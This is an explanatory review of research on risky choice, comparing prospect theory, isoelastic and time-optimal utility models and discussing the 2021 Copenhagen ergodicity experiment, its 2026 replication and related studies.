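The Zurich and Beijing minorities are almost identical, but the majorities differ considerably. The Beijing majority distorts probabilities even more than the Zurich one, but its value function is much more curved, with an exponent of 0.38 instead of 0.90. This curvature cancels most of the attraction of the long shot and makes the near-certain prize unattractive. One set of parameters would therefore fit badly even among people who follow prospect theory.

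Expected utility accounts for about half the choices in Florida but only a fifth of the people in Zurich and Beijing, because the studies used different units and different tasks. Participants in the Florida experiment chose between two gambles and never saw a probability between 0 and 13%. Bruhin and colleagues asked for the sure amount that was worth as much as a gamble, with probabilities from 5% to 95%. Harrison and Rutström quote a review by the economist Chris Starmer, who found that people come closer to expected utility when all the possible outcomes have some chance of occurring. That condition isn't met when one of the options is a sure amount.

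In both studies, the people or choices that fit expected utility are close to risk neutral. Harrison and Rutström's estimate corresponds to an η of about 0.15, and Bruhin and colleagues' minority in Zurich has an η of 0.01. Both are far from logarithmic utility's η of 1, although x in these studies is the money at stake in the experiment rather than a growing balance.

### Predicting the same person's later choices

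Glöckner and Pachur (2012), in *Cognitive models of risky choice*, fitted cumulative prospect theory to each participant's choices in two sessions a week apart, to test whether the parameters reflected more than chance features of one session. All the parameters were correlated across the sessions, especially in a simple version of the theory. The individually fitted theory also predicted people's choices better than expected value, various rules of thumb or the same theory with fixed parameters.

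This is good evidence that people really differ. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory over isoelastic utility, because the rival models had no adjustable parameters. Fitting a single η per person might have produced much of the same improvement.

Individual estimates can also change a lot between sessions even when they correlate. *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012) covers 86 people who answered the questions twice, a month apart. The group's estimates were very stable, but a third of the people changed significantly. Hierarchical estimation makes individual parameters more stable, though part of that gain could come from shrinkage towards the group. An experiment that looks for a change in η between two sessions has to account for people who would have changed anyway.

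### Nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles

In a study with a few dozen pairs of gambles, a theory can look better or worse than it is by chance. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. They used neural networks, which can learn almost any function from enough examples, to find out how well each theory could predict people's choices at best.

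The expected utility network could learn any utility function but had to weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. The prospect theory network could also learn any probability weighting function. A third, unrestricted network could use all the information about both gambles. Each network learned from about 9,000 pairs and predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble in the other 1,000 or so. The table shows how often each network correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

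| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility, any utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, any value and weighting functions | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

Prospect theory's advantage over expected utility is less than one percentage point. The learned utility function was already asymmetric between gains and losses, which gave expected utility some of the flexibility usually found only in prospect theory. The comparison therefore mainly measures the effect of probability weighting. An isoelastic function would have done worse. The learned weighting function also overweighted small and medium probabilities much less than classic studies suggest, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to the wider range of gambles.

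With little data, the 1992 version of prospect theory predicted better than the simpler version without rank dependence, but with more data the simpler version predicted better. The difference was slight, but it adds to the doubts about rank dependence.

The unrestricted network did better mainly because it could let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair. Isoelastic utility, prospect theory and the time-optimal model value each gamble separately, so they cannot represent this dependence. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 existing theories, some of which allow such context effects, and none did better than prospect theory.

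Their own model mixes two utility functions, one symmetric and one loss averse, and two weighting functions, one linear and one that overweights small probabilities. The features of both gambles determine how much each function counts, and the model assigns a fixed probability of error to pairs in which one gamble dominates the other. It predicted choices nearly as well as the unrestricted network. The size and spread of the outcomes had the most influence on which utility function applied, so the same population can look loss averse on some gambles and not on others.

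Most of these results concern the proportion of people who chose each gamble. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the mixture to individual participants and used it to predict choices they had left out of that adjustment. Its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best conventional form of prospect theory. They found similar results in a second set of 1,000 pairs with new participants.

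### Completeness

An accuracy of 82% is hard to judge without knowing what is possible. People disagree with one another and with themselves, so no model that makes one prediction per gamble can be right about everyone. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes a scale that takes this limit into account:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

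The baseline is a crude rule that any serious model should beat. A flexible statistical method, such as a machine-learned model, estimates the lowest achievable error. A completeness of 0 means the model predicts no better than the baseline, and 1 means it captures all the predictable variation.

The standard test case is Bruhin and colleagues' first Zurich experiment, in which 179 people valued 25 gambles with only gains. One gamble, a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs, has an expected value of 19 francs, but the average answer was 15.16, and individual answers ranged from 1 to 20. The lowest achievable error is the error from predicting the average answer that other participants gave to the same gamble. Einsiedler used the midpoint between the two prizes as the baseline. The last column below shows completeness recalculated from the same errors, with expected value as the baseline.

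| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness, midpoint baseline | Completeness, expected value baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint of the prizes | 133.7 | 0 | – |
| Expected value | 98.2 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 89.3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Prospect theory | 63.7 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average of other people's answers | 61.7 | 1 | 1 |

Expected utility captures most of the predictable variation if what expected value already explains is counted, but only a quarter if it is not. Prospect theory is nearly complete by either measure. A completeness figure therefore means little unless the baseline is stated.

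Prospect theory can also be nearly complete without accurately predicting a particular person's answer. The lowest achievable error of 61.7 corresponds to a typical miss of about 8 francs, and almost all of that miss remains when one set of parameters is used for everyone. Einsiedler also tested whether each theory could reproduce the spread of answers if people had different parameters. Expected utility could not, and it predicted individual respondents' answers worse than a method that used no information about the person.

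The same scale gives a different result for the large data set. With a coin toss as the baseline and the unrestricted network as the limit, the accuracies that Peterson and colleagues report correspond to a completeness of 0.90 for expected utility and 0.93 for prospect theory. These figures are based on how often a theory predicts the majority choice, not on squared errors, so they aren't strictly comparable with the Zurich ones. But the difference between the two data sets is too large for the measure alone to explain. In many randomly varied pairs, one gamble is probably attractive enough that any reasonable theory would predict its choice, whereas the Zurich task requires an exact price at probabilities where weighting matters most.

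### Restrictiveness

High completeness is less impressive if the model could have fitted any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measured this flexibility with artificial data. They generated 100 random sets of answers to the Zurich gambles, constrained only so that each answer lay between the gamble's two prizes and a better gamble never got a lower value. Then they fitted each model to every set and divided its error by the error of expected value. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the model fits every random set perfectly and 1 if it never improves on expected value.

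| Free parameters | Completeness on real answers | Restrictiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value curvature and both weighting parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Value curvature and γ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Both weighting parameters | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Value curvature only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

With three parameters, prospect theory removes 71% of expected value's error on random answers and 95% on real ones. Much of its success therefore comes from flexibility, but not all, since it fits real answers better than random ones. Expected utility removes 19% of the error on random answers and 18% on real ones, so it fits human answers no better than random ones. It is a restrictive model, and the patterns it excludes include those found in people's actual choices.

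The two middle rows both have two free parameters, yet the version with only probability weighting is more complete and also more restrictive. AIC and BIC would penalize the two versions equally. Restrictiveness depends on how the artificial data are generated, and modest changes to that method moved the full model's score between 0.17 and 0.41. On gambles with three outcomes, where the theory is less flexible, the score was 0.50.

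The 2020 calculation behind these figures used a gamble's value under the theory as the predicted price, without converting it back into francs. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, make the conversion and generate the artificial data differently. In their results, fixing δ at 1 while keeping value curvature and γ barely lowers completeness and raises restrictiveness from 0.12 to 0.58. The best pair of parameters is therefore different from the one in the 2020 calculation, but both pairs include γ. The version with γ alone is also more complete and more restrictive than the one with value curvature and δ.

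Fudenberg, Gao and You also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the average answers and asked it for a program that predicts certainty equivalents, without suggesting a theory. When the model could run and test code, its programs reached a completeness of 0.989. In all ten runs on the human data, the programs combined a utility function with probability weighting, but on artificial data they did so only 10% of the time. This suggests that the form suits the human answers and was not just the model's default. However, the experiment's data are public, so they may have been in the model's training data.

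Another way to limit flexibility is not to fit the models at all. Einsiedler drew parameters at random from distributions based on earlier studies and used them to predict the Zurich answers. Against the midpoint baseline, prospect theory had an average completeness of 0.64 and expected utility 0.52. Expected value, which has no parameters, had 0.49. Prospect theory's lead over expected value was therefore 0.15, down from 0.48 with fitted parameters, so most of that lead depends on fitting parameters to the group.

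With parameters drawn evenly from the whole permitted range, both theories did worse than the midpoint, and prospect theory did worse than expected utility. But both are restrictive when their parameters are limited to the usual values. Prospect theory scores 0.96 and expected utility 0.88 on Einsiedler's own scale of restrictiveness, which also counts how narrow the plausible range of parameters is. The complaint that prospect theory can fit anything applies to its formula, but much less so when the parameters take the values researchers normally expect.

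### When one parameter is enough

A person of the majority type in Zurich values an even chance of 100 francs at about 42 francs. An isoelastic model with an η of 0.19 gives exactly the same price, so no one could tell the two apart using that gamble alone. The two sets of parameters give very different prices at other probabilities.

| Chance of winning 100 francs | Zurich majority type | Isoelastic utility, η = 0.19 |
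| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 42 | 42 |
| 95% | 73 | 94 |

No other η fits both extremes, because the first price requires risk seeking and the last requires strong risk aversion. The extra parameters of probability weighting are justified when an experiment includes both kinds of gamble, particularly if people have to compare them with sure amounts. When all probabilities are moderate, one parameter can fit nearly as well. One parameter can also be enough for the minority who weight probabilities almost linearly, provided that they don't give losses special treatment.

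In Zurich, prospect theory had near-perfect completeness and expected utility scored poorly. Neither result can be assumed to hold for the Copenhagen gambles, because they have only 50/50 chances.

The wider comparisons are also limited because they use one-off gambles. Harrison and Rutström paid out three of each person's 60 choices, picked at random, and Peterson and colleagues paid out one. Winnings from one choice never became the stake for the next, so nobody's wealth could grow or shrink multiplicatively. If participants treated the payments as additions to their wealth, the strict time-optimal model would predict that they maximise expected value. Only about a fifth of Bruhin and colleagues' participants did so, which is some evidence against the strict model. However, none of these experiments changed the dynamics, so they cannot test the model's central prediction that each person's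 η changes with the dynamics.

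## The 2021 Copenhagen experiment: three models, eighteen people

Testing the time-optimal model requires exposing the same people to both additive and multiplicative dynamics. Meder and colleagues did this in the summer of 2017, as part of a brain-imaging study of how people respond to changes in wealth. Each participant came to a Copenhagen research centre on two days, one for each kind of dynamics, for about three hours each time, and made all their choices inside a scanner. The order of the two days varied between participants.

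In *The Copenhagen experiment*, a blog post written before the results came out, Peters argued that if people switched between linear and logarithmic utility as predicted, this would falsify expected utility theory. Peters, who had no part in the design, also thought it quite likely that people would use logarithmic utility on both days, because most of life is multiplicative and a few hours in a laboratory may not change old habits.

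### Learning the images

Participants began each day with 1,000 kroner (about $155) of in-game wealth and spent about the first hour watching it change. The screen showed the current balance in the middle. When a participant pressed a button, an abstract image appeared and the balance went up or down. Each day had nine images.

| Day | Effects of the nine images |
| --- | --- |
| Additive | −428, −321, −214, −107, 0, +107, +214, +321, +428 kroner |
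| Multiplicative | four losses (×0.447, ×0.546, ×0.668, ×0.818), no change (×1) and four gains (×1.223, ×1.496, ×1.830, ×2.239) |

The instructions were the same on both days, and nobody told the participants that the days differed. They had to work out from the balance whether an image was worth a fixed sum or a fixed proportion of their wealth.

Every image appeared 37 times, so gains and losses cancelled out and the balance returned to 1,000 kroner. The computer discarded any sequence that would have taken the balance below zero or above 5,000 kroner along the way. One more image then set the balance for the rest of the day, between 572 and 1,428 kroner on the additive day and between 447 and 2,239 kroner on the multiplicative day.

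### Choosing without seeing the outcomes

After a short break, participants made 312 choices, one about every ten seconds. Two images appeared on the left, and two more on the right a few seconds later. Participants had to judge the gambles from memory. Anyone who responded too late got one of the worst images.

Participants never saw the result of a gamble. At the end of the day, the computer picked ten of their chosen gambles at random, drew an outcome for each and applied all ten to the balance. Participants kept the money, up to 2,000 kroner per day, and received another 1,020 kroner for their time.

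Hiding the outcomes stopped participants from favouring images that had recently paid off, but it also meant that they did not see their wealth grow or shrink while choosing. The dynamics were present only in what participants had learned earlier and in the ten outcomes to come.

Ten outcomes are enough to make growth matter. In an example from Peters, a wide gamble multiplies wealth by 2.239 or 0.447, and a narrow one multiplies it by 1.496 or 0.818. The wide gamble raises expected wealth by 34% and the narrow one by 16%, so a person with linear utility takes the wide one. But in the long run, wealth does not grow under the wide gamble, while it grows by about 10.6% per round under the narrow one. If all ten outcomes came from this pair, the median final balance before the limit on payouts would be 2.7 times the starting balance for someone who always took the narrow gamble, and equal to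 the starting balance for someone who always took the wide one.

Meder and colleagues recruited 20 people. One fell asleep, and another did no better than chance on choices where one gamble was plainly better. The remaining 18, six of them women, were between 20 and 38 years old. The researchers had excluded anyone with expertise in finance, economics, mathematics or similar fields, so few participants probably knew Kelly's rule. They based the planned sample size on general guidelines for brain imaging and did not calculate how many people a comparison of choice models would need.

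### The three models as fitted

All three models use the same choice rule, so they differ only in the parameters of the utility function.

| Model | Utility parameters per person | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-optimal | one η for each day | group mean of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day |
| Isoelastic | one η for both days | group mean between −2.5 and 2.5 |
| Prospect theory | α for gains, α for losses and λ, the same on both days | α between 0 and 1, λ between 1 and 5 |

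Within these limits, the priors on the group means were flat, and for α, λ and β they were flat on a logarithmic scale. The prospect theory model had no probability weighting, and its lower limit on λ meant it could not represent anyone who gives losses less weight than gains.

In the time-optimal and isoelastic models, the standard deviation of η between people could range from 0.01 to 1.6. This makes the fitted time-optimal model much looser than the strict one. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a person with an η of 0.5 on both days is only one standard deviation from the group mean each day. The model can therefore describe someone who doesn't adapt at all, although such a person is less typical under it.

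Meder and colleagues also fitted a separate isoelastic model, outside the model comparison, to measure how far η changed between days without assuming the answer. This model gives each person one η per day and lets both group means lie anywhere between −2.5 and 2.5.

### Where linear and logarithmic utility disagree

The first analysis used only the 25 trials per day on which linear and logarithmic utility favour different gambles. It measured how often participants chose the gamble that logarithmic utility favours, so it did not require estimates of η.

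| | Additive day | Multiplicative day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices favouring logarithmic utility | 49.3% | 71.8% |
| 95% credible interval | 39.5% to 59.1% | 62.5% to 81.2% |

The 22.5 percentage point rise is in the direction the time-optimal model predicts, with a Bayes factor of 52 in favour of an increase. The preference for logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day is also clear, with a Bayes factor of 460.

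The time-optimal model failed on the additive day. It predicted that participants would favour linear utility, but their choices split almost evenly, and the Bayes factor of 3.7 is moderate evidence against the predicted preference. Over the two days, always predicting the logarithmic choice would have been right on 60.6% of these trials, and the time-optimal prediction would have been right on 61.2%, which is hardly better. Peters's hunch that logarithmic utility would do better than linear utility over both days together was correct here.

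A fixed η could also produce the rise between the days. On the multiplicative day, the pairs of mixed gambles on which the two functions disagree have switching points between 0.01 and 0.63. On the additive day, at a balance of 1,000 kroner, such pairs have switching points between 0.65 and 0.93. Someone with a constant η of 0.64 who made no mistakes would therefore always take the logarithmic choice on the first set and the linear choice on the second. Counting choices can't distinguish this person from a growth maximiser, but estimating η from all the choices can, because the estimate takes each pair's amounts into account.

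### Risk aversion on the two days

The estimates from all 312 choices per day are much closer to the time-optimal predictions. For the whole group, the most probable value of η was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. Individual estimates rose for all 18 people, by an average of 1.001 (95% credible interval 0.829 to 1.172).

Both levels are about 0.15 higher than predicted, so the difference between them matches the prediction better than the levels do. Meder and colleagues suggest that imperfect memory could be the reason. A participant who isn't sure whether an image multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 1.8 faces extra uncertainty in every gamble and may look more cautious than they are.

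They also measured how far each person's pair of estimates was from each theory's prediction. The time-optimal model predicts a single point, η = 0 and η = 1. A fixed η allows any point where the two values are equal, and the researchers used the one nearest to each person's estimates. Someone with estimates of 0.15 and 1.15 is about 0.21 from the time-optimal point and 0.71 from the nearest fixed η. All 18 people were closer to the time-optimal point, even though a fixed η could match any point on a line.

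The Bayes factors for these tests are about 29 million for the rise in η and 280 billion for the distances. They are probably too large, because they come from t-tests on hierarchical estimates. The raw choices were less uniform than the estimates. The share of logarithmic choices rose by a mean of 22.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 25. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about one person in five would show no increase. Some of that variation is chance, since each share comes from only 25 choices. Still, the finding that every participant changed is based on the fitted parameters and may not hold for everyone's observed choices.

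The order of the two days does not explain the rise, because people who had the multiplicative day first became less risk averse on the second day, and people who had it second became more risk averse. Age and gender did not help explain the estimates either.

The size of the amounts is harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise in η. A possible change in wealth averaged 413 kroner on the multiplicative day and 268 on the additive day, and larger stakes can make people more cautious. Meder and colleagues found no evidence that differences in how much wealth fluctuated during the learning phase could account for the rise. But their check relies on differences between participants, and the amounts were larger on the multiplicative day for practically everyone.

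Participants whose η was closer to the time-optimal value also chose gambles with higher growth rates. The rank correlation between distance from that value and growth was −0.43 on the additive day and −0.50 on the multiplicative day. This supports the view that the η estimates describe something real in people's choices. It is only weak evidence about their motives, because choosing as if η had the growth-maximising value leads to faster growth whatever the person's reason.

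### An η near 0 without a preference for linear utility

The even split on the additive day seems to contradict an η of 0.15. At a balance of 1,000 kroner, consider a wide gamble of +428 or −428 and a narrow one of +107 or −214. The wide gamble has an expected change of 0 and the narrow one −53.5 kroner, so a person with linear utility would prefer the wide one. A person with logarithmic utility would prefer the narrow one, and the preference switches at an η of 0.65. With an η of 0.15 and a β of 0.1, a person would take the wide gamble 81% of the time. The participants' overall split was closer to 50%.

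Part of the explanation may be that these trials were unusually hard. Expected changes on the additive day differ in steps of 53.5 kroner, and at this balance they differ by just one step in every pair on which the two functions disagree. A person with linear utility who remembers the images imperfectly would often get such pairs wrong. On the multiplicative day, the options in the corresponding pairs typically differ by about 100 kroner in certainty equivalent for a growth maximiser with 1,000 kroner. The same amount of confusion would therefore hide linear utility on the additive day more than logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day. Confusion alone should still leave a slight majority of linear choices, and the credible interval allows for a majority of up to about 60%.

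The two results also come from different choices. On the additive day, there were 36 distinct pairs in which neither gamble dominates. In 14 of them the gambles have equal expected values, and participants saw each of those 14 pairs four times. Linear utility favours neither gamble in these pairs, so the 56 trials are not among the 25 in the first analysis, but they do affect the estimate of η. A person who divides their choices evenly on them looks risk neutral, whereas someone with an η of 0.5 would lean towards the narrow gamble. If most participants had no strong preference on these trials, the trials could pull the estimate towards 0 despite the result on the other 25.

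The additive shares also varied between participants, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about twice what chance would produce if everyone had the same tendency. Some participants probably favoured linear utility on these trials while others favoured logarithmic utility. If so, the average of 49% describes few of them.

The prior on β may also have affected the estimates. It kept the group's typical β at 0.1 or above, though individuals could be lower. With linear utility and a β of 0.1, the model predicts that people will choose the gamble with the higher expected value at least 99.5% of the time. People choosing from memory are unlikely to be so consistent. Raising η from 0 to 0.15 shrinks differences in utility by a factor of nearly three at 1,000 kroner, which lets the model predict more mistakes without lowering β. Some of the apparent risk aversion on the additive day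 could therefore be noise in people's choices.

The even split still does not support linear utility. The evidence that participants were less cautious on the additive day is considerably stronger than the evidence that they were risk neutral, which depends on the fitted model. Simulating choices from that model would show whether it can reproduce the 49%.

### The contest between the three models

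For most participants, the latent mixture model put most of the probability on the time-optimal model. The time-optimal model's protected exceedance probability was 0.976, so if the participants were a random sample of their population, it was very probably the most common of the three models in that population.

Meder and colleagues report Bayes factors of 76.9 for the time-optimal model over prospect theory and 80.6 over isoelastic utility. Dividing the time-optimal model's exceedance probability, 0.976, by these numbers gives 0.0127 and 0.0121, and the three probabilities add up to 1. The Bayes factors therefore appear to be ratios of exceedance probabilities. If so, a value of 77 means that the time-optimal model is 77 times more likely than prospect theory to be the most common model, not that the choices were 77 times more probable under it.

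The isoelastic model did worse because it had to use one η for both days. If a person's η is really 0.15 on one day and 1.15 on the other, a single value of 0.65 is off by 0.5 on each day. Prospect theory had more parameters, but none of them could change between days either. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that most of these people behaved differently on the two days in a way that fixed parameters could not capture. It is weaker evidence that they were maximising growth, because only the time-optimal model allowed any change between days.

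### Recovery tests

Meder and colleagues tested parameter recovery by simulating 20 people for each of the 25 combinations of η across the two days, with η set to −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 on each day. The analysis recovered the true values accurately, even when η was the same on both days, so it does not seem to produce a false rise in η. It also identified the right model every time in the model recovery test.

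Both tests cover only the statistical part of the experiment, but the real participants also had to recall images they had learned up to an hour before. These recovery tests would not reveal whether imperfect memory affected caution differently on the two days. Meder and colleagues found no sign that the estimates were less precise on one day than the other, which is some evidence that participants had learned both sets of images about equally well. In *The psychological and genes’ eye view of ergodicity economics*, Collins (2024) still objects to the images because they add ambiguity to choices that were supposed to involve only known risks.

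### How far the result carries

Meder and colleagues conclude only that "time optimal behavior is possible in at least some subjects" under specific laboratory conditions. They call for replication at several centres before anyone treats it as a general pattern.

The researchers defend the small sample by arguing that each person made more than 600 choices for high stakes, and that Bayes factors already account for the amount of data. This is a reasonable defence of the findings about these 18 people. But they were young volunteers from a recruitment website, and more choices per person would not make them representative of other people.

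Other features of the experiment may also have affected the results. The payments could exceed what participants had left to spend in a typical month, so people might adapt less when the stakes are low. Outside the laboratory, people usually see how a decision turned out before they make the next one. The experiment also covered only two kinds of dynamics, although the theory predicts a different utility function for each of many others. Because participants could not end a day in debt, the additive day only approximated the unlimited additive dynamics for which linear utility maximises growth. Skjold and colleagues list further criticisms, including that the wealth participants could anticipate differed between the days. They tried to remove this difference in their own experiment.

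Real wealth changes in more complicated ways than in the experiment, and over much longer periods. Meder and colleagues consider it at least plausible that people could adapt to its dynamics too, because the participants approximated the growth-maximising strategy from memory, without numbers or a calculator.

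## The 2026 replication and other tests of changing dynamics

The 2021 result came from 18 people who did not see their wealth change while choosing. Skjold and colleagues tested whether η would still rise in a larger group and in a design without several of the first experiment's faults. Before collecting the main data, they registered their plan, analysis code and pilot data as *Are risk preferences optimal?* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2023). The results appeared in July 2026.

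### What changed from the 2021 design

The new experiment kept the abstract images, the coin tosses and the two kinds of dynamics. These are the main differences:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance during the choices | not shown | on screen, updated after every choice |
| Choices that affected wealth | ten of 312 per day | all 160 per session |
| Learning sequences | filtered to stay between 0 and 5,000 kroner | random, without limits |
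| Setting | brain scanner, two days | laptops, one day with a break |
| People analysed | 18 | 58 |

In the 2021 study, participants had to guess their balance while making choices. With additive gambles, the choice of someone with an η of 1 depends on their balance, so a wrong guess could make their η appear different. The 2026 replication kept the balance in the middle of the screen. After each choice, a simulated coin toss picked one of the gamble's two images, and the balance changed immediately.

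When only ten choices count, it is also unclear what final wealth a participant expects. This time every choice counted, and the payout was proportional to the final balance. The payout could range from 0 to 5,000 kroner and averaged 500 (about $75), and participants received another 500 kroner for taking part.

The 2021 experiment filtered its learning sequences, which affected the two days differently. In 2026 the computer drew every image at random, in three runs of 45 images per session, and reset the balance to 1,000 points before each run. With these images, about 37% of additive runs should end below zero. A multiplicative balance never reaches zero, but about a third of multiplicative runs should end below 18 points or above 16,000. The two sessions therefore still looked very different to participants, but now because of the dynamics rather than the filter.

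Additive gambles become less informative about η as wealth grows, which is a problem when a participant's balance can move freely. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (Price and Connaughton, 2023) showed this with simulated agents that repeatedly chose between a known change in wealth and a random one. For a range of dynamics between additive and multiplicative, the agents generally became harder to tell apart as they grew richer. Skjold and colleagues therefore intervened when a participant's balance left a set range during the decision task, and tried to make the intervention hard to notice. They also left out trials in which wealth was negative or could have become negative.

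### The stopping rule

The plan was to test at least 50 people and stop once the Bayes factor for or against a rise in η passed 10, or once 150 people had been tested. In simulated experiments with no real rise, this rule led to the right conclusion 71.8% of the time, the wrong one 1.6% of the time and no conclusion the rest of the time. When the simulated rise was half a standard deviation, the rule always detected it.

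The team recruited 68 people, then excluded two who did not meet the entry criteria and eight who scored below 80% on a test of whether they had learned which images were better. That left 58 people, 25 of them women, aged 18 to 48. As in 2021, the researchers had turned away anyone with training in finance, mathematics or similar subjects.

The final Bayes factor was so far above the threshold of 10 that the evidence must have passed it early. The minimum of 50 people probably affected the sample size more than the threshold did.

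### The three models, and the one left out

| Model | η in the additive session | η in the multiplicative session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-optimal | varies between people around 0 | varies between people around 1 |
| Weak time-optimal | any value | higher than the same person's additive η |
| Fixed η | any value | the same as the person's additive η |

The weak time-optimal model predicts only that people become more cautious under multiplicative dynamics. Skjold and colleagues included it because participants had several reasons to deviate from the exact time-optimal values of η. The sessions were short, nobody could lose their own money, and the wealth controls interfered with the dynamics. The preregistered main test compared this weak model with one in which η is fixed, so the stopping rule also concerned only the direction of the change.

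Prospect theory was not among the models, so the experiment can't show whether the theory would have predicted these choices better or worse than the time-optimal model.

### The estimates of η

For the group, the most probable η was 0.10 in the additive session (95% credible interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative session (0.66 to 1.46). Both values are slightly closer to the predictions than the 2021 values of 0.15 and 1.15. The wide multiplicative interval excludes square-root utility (η = 0.5) but includes 0.7 and 1.4, so the data do not establish that people's utility was exactly logarithmic.

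The additive estimate is again a little above 0, but this time the interval includes 0. Skjold and colleagues suggest that participants carried over a habit from ordinary life, where people who have no money or are in debt face interest or default and can't just keep playing.

All 58 individual estimates rose between the additive and the multiplicative session. The preregistered t-test gave a Bayes factor of about 10^43 in favour of a rise, and the average rise was almost six times the standard deviation of the individual rises. Shrinkage in the hierarchical model exaggerates such figures, but it cannot fully explain an effect this large. Even if shrinkage had reduced that standard deviation to 36% of its original size, as in the earlier example with Anna, the average rise would still be more than two standard deviations. Estimates made separately for each person, without shrinkage, are more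 spread out but also centre on a clear rise.

### Personal differences that remain

The correlation between people's η in the additive session and their η in the multiplicative session was 0.44 (0.21 to 0.63), so those who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other. If people differed only by chance once the dynamics were taken into account, η in one session would not predict η in the other.

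The strict time-optimal model does not allow for such differences. Neither does Lawson's version with a personal factor, which still gives everyone an η of 0 under additive dynamics. A model that fits these data must include both a shift between sessions and a personal level of caution that carries over from one session to the next.

Participants also filled in two standard questionnaires about their attitudes to risk in areas such as health, recreation and investment. Neither their answers nor their age, sex or income helped predict η. The only useful predictor was the same person's η in the other session, and the evidence for that was moderate in this analysis, with Bayes factors of 8.5 and 7.3.

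### What a Bayes factor of 10^121 means

In the latent mixture model, the group Bayes factor for the time-optimal model over fixed η was about 4 × 10^121. This is the product of the individual Bayes factors for 58 people, so their geometric mean is about 125, which is strong evidence.

Each person made up to 320 choices, so a factor of 125 per person is a factor of about 1.015 per choice (the 320th root of 125). If the fixed-η model gives a typical choice a probability of 60%, the time-optimal model gives it about 61%. This difference is too small to notice in a single choice, but it compounds to a factor of 10^121 over more than 18,000 choices.

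Skjold and colleagues also ran the same comparison on the 2021 data and found a group Bayes factor of about 5 × 10^37. For 18 people, that is about 124 per person, practically the same as in 2026, although the new participants each made about half as many choices. The much larger exponent in the new experiment therefore reflects its larger number of participants.

The exponent is approximate because multiplying 58 individual Bayes factors compounds their small simulation errors. The protected exceedance probability, which does not assume that everyone follows the same model, was 0.9994, so the time-optimal model was almost certainly the more common of the two in the population.

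Most of the evidence comes from the rise in η, not from the exact values of 0 and 1. The weak model, which predicts only the rise, beat fixed η by a factor of about 7 × 10^111, or 85 per person. Predicting the exact values raises the per-person factor to 125, an increase of only about 50%. The two figures come from separate analyses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a rival model that predicts the rise for a different reason could do nearly as well.

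### Checks for other explanations

Apart from their dynamics, the two sessions could have differed in how lucky a participant was, how much wealth they ended up with and how much that wealth fluctuated. Skjold and colleagues tested whether such differences predicted how much a person's η rose, and found moderate to strong evidence that they did not.

Like the 2021 check, this one can detect a cause only if it affected some participants more than others. If larger fluctuations made all 58 people more cautious by a similar amount, a regression across people would not detect it.

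Showing the outcomes also meant that participants might repeat whatever had just paid off, a problem the 2021 design had avoided. The researchers checked whether participants tended to stay with the same side of the screen, or with the wider gamble, after a win, and found that these habits could not account for the results. The rise in η appeared in both halves of the choices, so it did not depend on participants still learning the images while they chose. Participants were about equally accurate on the image test in both sessions, so confusion about the multiplicative images is less likely to have caused the extra caution.

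The pilot study for the new experiment used the same procedure and gave a similar result, with a group Bayes factor of about 3 × 10^40 for the time-optimal model over fixed η. In the pilot and the main study, η was close to the predicted values of 0 and 1, whereas the participants in 2021 were generally somewhat more cautious than predicted. The reanalysis of the pilot and 2021 data, like the main study, compared only the time-optimal model with fixed η.

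### Students with and without a clock

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, used a much simpler design. In an online task, economics students in Brussels each started with a fictional €1,000 and made 40 choices under each kind of dynamics. They saw the actual amounts or factors instead of images. They didn't learn their outcomes until the end, when the six with the most capital won cash prizes. Of 100 students, 81 passed a check with easy choices.

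In every main pair, both gambles had the same expected value but one was riskier. For example, a gamble that multiplies wealth by 1.4 or 0.7 and one that multiplies it by 1.2 or 0.9 both raise expected wealth by 5%, but over many rounds the first shrinks wealth by about 1% per round and the second increases it by about 4%. A growth maximiser therefore takes the safer gamble. Under additive dynamics, two gambles with the same expected value also have the same growth rate, so a growth maximiser is indifferent. Because of this, the researchers could count safe choices without assuming any particular utility function.

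About half the students saw a clock that counted up from the moment each pair appeared. The clock had no consequences, but these students finished somewhat faster, with a median of 579 seconds compared with 694 for the others. They also took the safer gamble more often than the others under multiplicative dynamics (P = 0.00007), but the clock made no detectable difference to choices under additive dynamics.

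Vanhoyweghen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that intuition favours growth. The P value overstates the statistical evidence. The test seems to have treated a student's answers to different pairs as independent, in which case the P value corresponds to a gap of only about seven percentage points. But some students are more cautious than others across all pairs, so their answers are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

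The published Brussels test compares students with and without time pressure within each kind of dynamics. It does not compare additive with multiplicative dynamics, because its researchers thought that risk was hard to compare between them. Skjold and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as an increase in risk aversion from additive to multiplicative dynamics under time pressure.

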